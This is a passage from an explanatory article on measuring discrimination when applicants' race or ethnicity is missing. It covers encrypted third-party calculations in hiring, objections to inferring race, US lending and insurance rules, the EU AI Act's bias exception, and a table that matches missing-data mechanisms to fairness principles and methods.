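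A candidate who declines to answer gets a dummy value that the calculation leaves out. The company receives a share for every candidate, so it can't tell who answered.

He and colleagues ran the calculation at a large European job platform on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates, which took about 46 minutes. On simulated data, the results matched an ordinary calculation almost exactly. The trial shows that the calculation works at scale. But the platform acted as the third party itself and used only ages and genders that candidates had already given it, so the trial can't show how many candidates would tell an outside organisation their ethnicity, or whether the company and the third party would refrain from pooling their shares.

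Encryption does not correct for who chooses to answer. He et al. ask candidates after the decision so that nobody feels pressure to disclose, but they acknowledge that the decision may affect candidates' willingness to answer. If successful candidates answer more often, disclosure depends on the decision, as in the second lender's case (iii). Deleting the records of candidates who did not answer then distorts the hiring rates.

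This can be corrected when only the hiring decision affects whether candidates answer. The joint calculation can count answers separately among hired and rejected candidates and weight them accordingly, without revealing who answered. If rejected candidates from one group are especially unlikely to answer, He and colleagues suggest reporting a range. They also propose inferring missing groups inside the encrypted calculation, so that no list of guesses exists afterwards, but warn that the model making the guesses could leak sensitive information.

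### Objections to inferring race

People object to inferring race for two main reasons. First, it misclassifies some groups more often than others. Methods based on names and addresses are less accurate for Black people outside Black neighbourhoods and for women who took a husband's surname. Second, the racial categories can fit people poorly even when the guess is right. Wang and colleagues describe Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software that compared people by skin type on the grounds that racial labels were too unstable and too broad.

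The other complaint is that people haven't consented to having their race inferred. They give a lender their name and address to get a loan, and few expect the lender to use those details to work out their race. Someone who left the race box blank has arguably refused already. An inferred label could also be used for marketing or exposed in a data breach.

One argument for inferring sensitive attributes is that discrimination nobody measures goes uncorrected, and the people who suffer it also have an interest in how their data is used. For instance, Elzayn and colleagues had to infer race to find the racial disparity in US tax audits.

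That reply is convincing for statistics about groups but much weaker for decisions about individuals. An audit can use probabilities, publish only totals and delete the rest, so no applicant's loan depends on a guess about their race. A system that sets a different cutoff for each inferred group uses that guess to decide who gets a loan, so a misclassified applicant could be denied one.

The reply also depends on the measurement being good enough to find discrimination. Inferred race can hide or exaggerate disparities, so Xin and colleagues recommend using it to diagnose possible problems, not as a definitive measure. That seems right, especially when a regulator is considering a fine.

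### What the law allows and requires

American credit law forbids some lenders to ask about race and requires others to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* lets a creditor request any information, with exceptions that include race. According to the FDIC, a US bank regulator, a creditor with no legal duty to collect the information may not ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, except in cases such as a self-test. A car lender therefore can't ask about race on its ordinary form, but it may be able to ask when testing its own compliance.

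The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) generally requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants about sensitive attributes such as race and sex, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*. A separate CFPB rule on small-business lending data has a compliance date of January 1, 2028.

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" for disparate impact from Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a facially neutral policy harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives the effective date as July 21, 2026, and reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

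The rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed one on October 29, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this suit as the second. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

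The CFPB now interprets ECOA to mean that an approval gap alone does not put a lender in breach. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and an unexplained gap may still be a reason to look for it. The CFPB's rule interprets only ECOA, and the courts could reject its interpretation.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring systems, to look for discriminatory bias during development and to monitor the systems in use. But data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. According to He and colleagues, this exception covers only the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, not the monitoring of their decisions afterwards.

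He and colleagues see explicit consent as the only realistic legal basis for monitoring after release. Employers can rarely rely on consent because candidates may feel unable to refuse, so the researchers' system uses an independent third party. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the AI Act's exception to companies that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. By He and colleagues' account, the proposal would still not cover monitoring after release. Its scope was under negotiation when they wrote, so a company should check the Act's current text before relying on the wider exception.

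Under EU discrimination law, a court looks at the circumstances, including whether the employer had a legitimate aim and used proportionate means. The law sets no numerical threshold like the American 0.8 ratio, so passing or failing a fairness test does not settle whether the employer discriminated illegally.

American insurance regulators have gone further in accepting inferred race. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination through insurers' use of outside consumer data and algorithms. Xin and colleagues describe a 2023 draft regulation for life insurance that would require annual tests:

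1. Infer each applicant's race from names and address using BIFSG.
2. Run a regression of approvals or premiums on inferred race, adjusting for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If a gap is statistically significant and exceeds a set size, test the outside data sources to see which of them contribute to it.

In 2024, an industry group proposed a looser version that also adjusts for the insurer's own model outputs. Suppose a flawed data source causes a model to give Black applicants worse scores, and everyone with the same score pays the same premium. The adjusted gap is then zero, even though Black applicants pay more because of the flaw. Xin and colleagues still called Colorado's testing framework a draft in 2026.

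New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, gives insurers more discretion. As Xin and colleagues summarise it, the regulator encourages numerical tests for disproportionate effects but prescribes no method. It does not expect insurers to collect extra data on protected groups for these tests, and it accepts groups "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies". An insurer could satisfy that wording with BIFSG labels.

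### From the reason for missingness to a principle

The table below is organized by the reason group membership is missing. Unmarked entries follow mathematically if the lender has identified that reason correctly, while entries marked "judgment" depend on what someone considers fair or good enough. Equalized odds and equal opportunity also require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which lenders usually don't know.

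| Why group membership is missing | Defensible principles | Defensible methods |
|---|---|---|
| A fault erased records completely at random | Any parity criterion, if the lender knows the outcomes it needs | Deletion, with a margin of error for each group |
| Disclosure depends only on the group | Any parity criterion, if the lender knows the outcomes it needs | Deletion; weighting by decision can add bias |
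| Disclosure depends only on the decision | Predictive parity; demographic parity after weighting | Deletion for predictive parity; weights based on the decision for demographic parity |
| Disclosure depends on the group and the decision together, as in case (ii) | Predictive parity; demographic parity only as a range | Deletion for predictive parity; bounds for demographic parity; following up a random sample of blanks (judgment) |
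| Nobody knows the reason, or it involves unrecorded facts | Whichever principle suits the decision, reported as a range (judgment) | Bounds and sensitivity analysis; the plausible limits are a judgment |
| Nobody asked, or the law restricts asking | Demographic parity, as a range or an estimate with stated assumptions (judgment) | A self-test or third party where the law allows; otherwise probabilities from names and addresses, with bounds (judgment) |
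| There are no group records and no useful proxies | Protecting the worst-off in low-stakes services such as autocomplete (judgment) | DRO or ARL; for loans, collecting group data from a sample first (judgment) |
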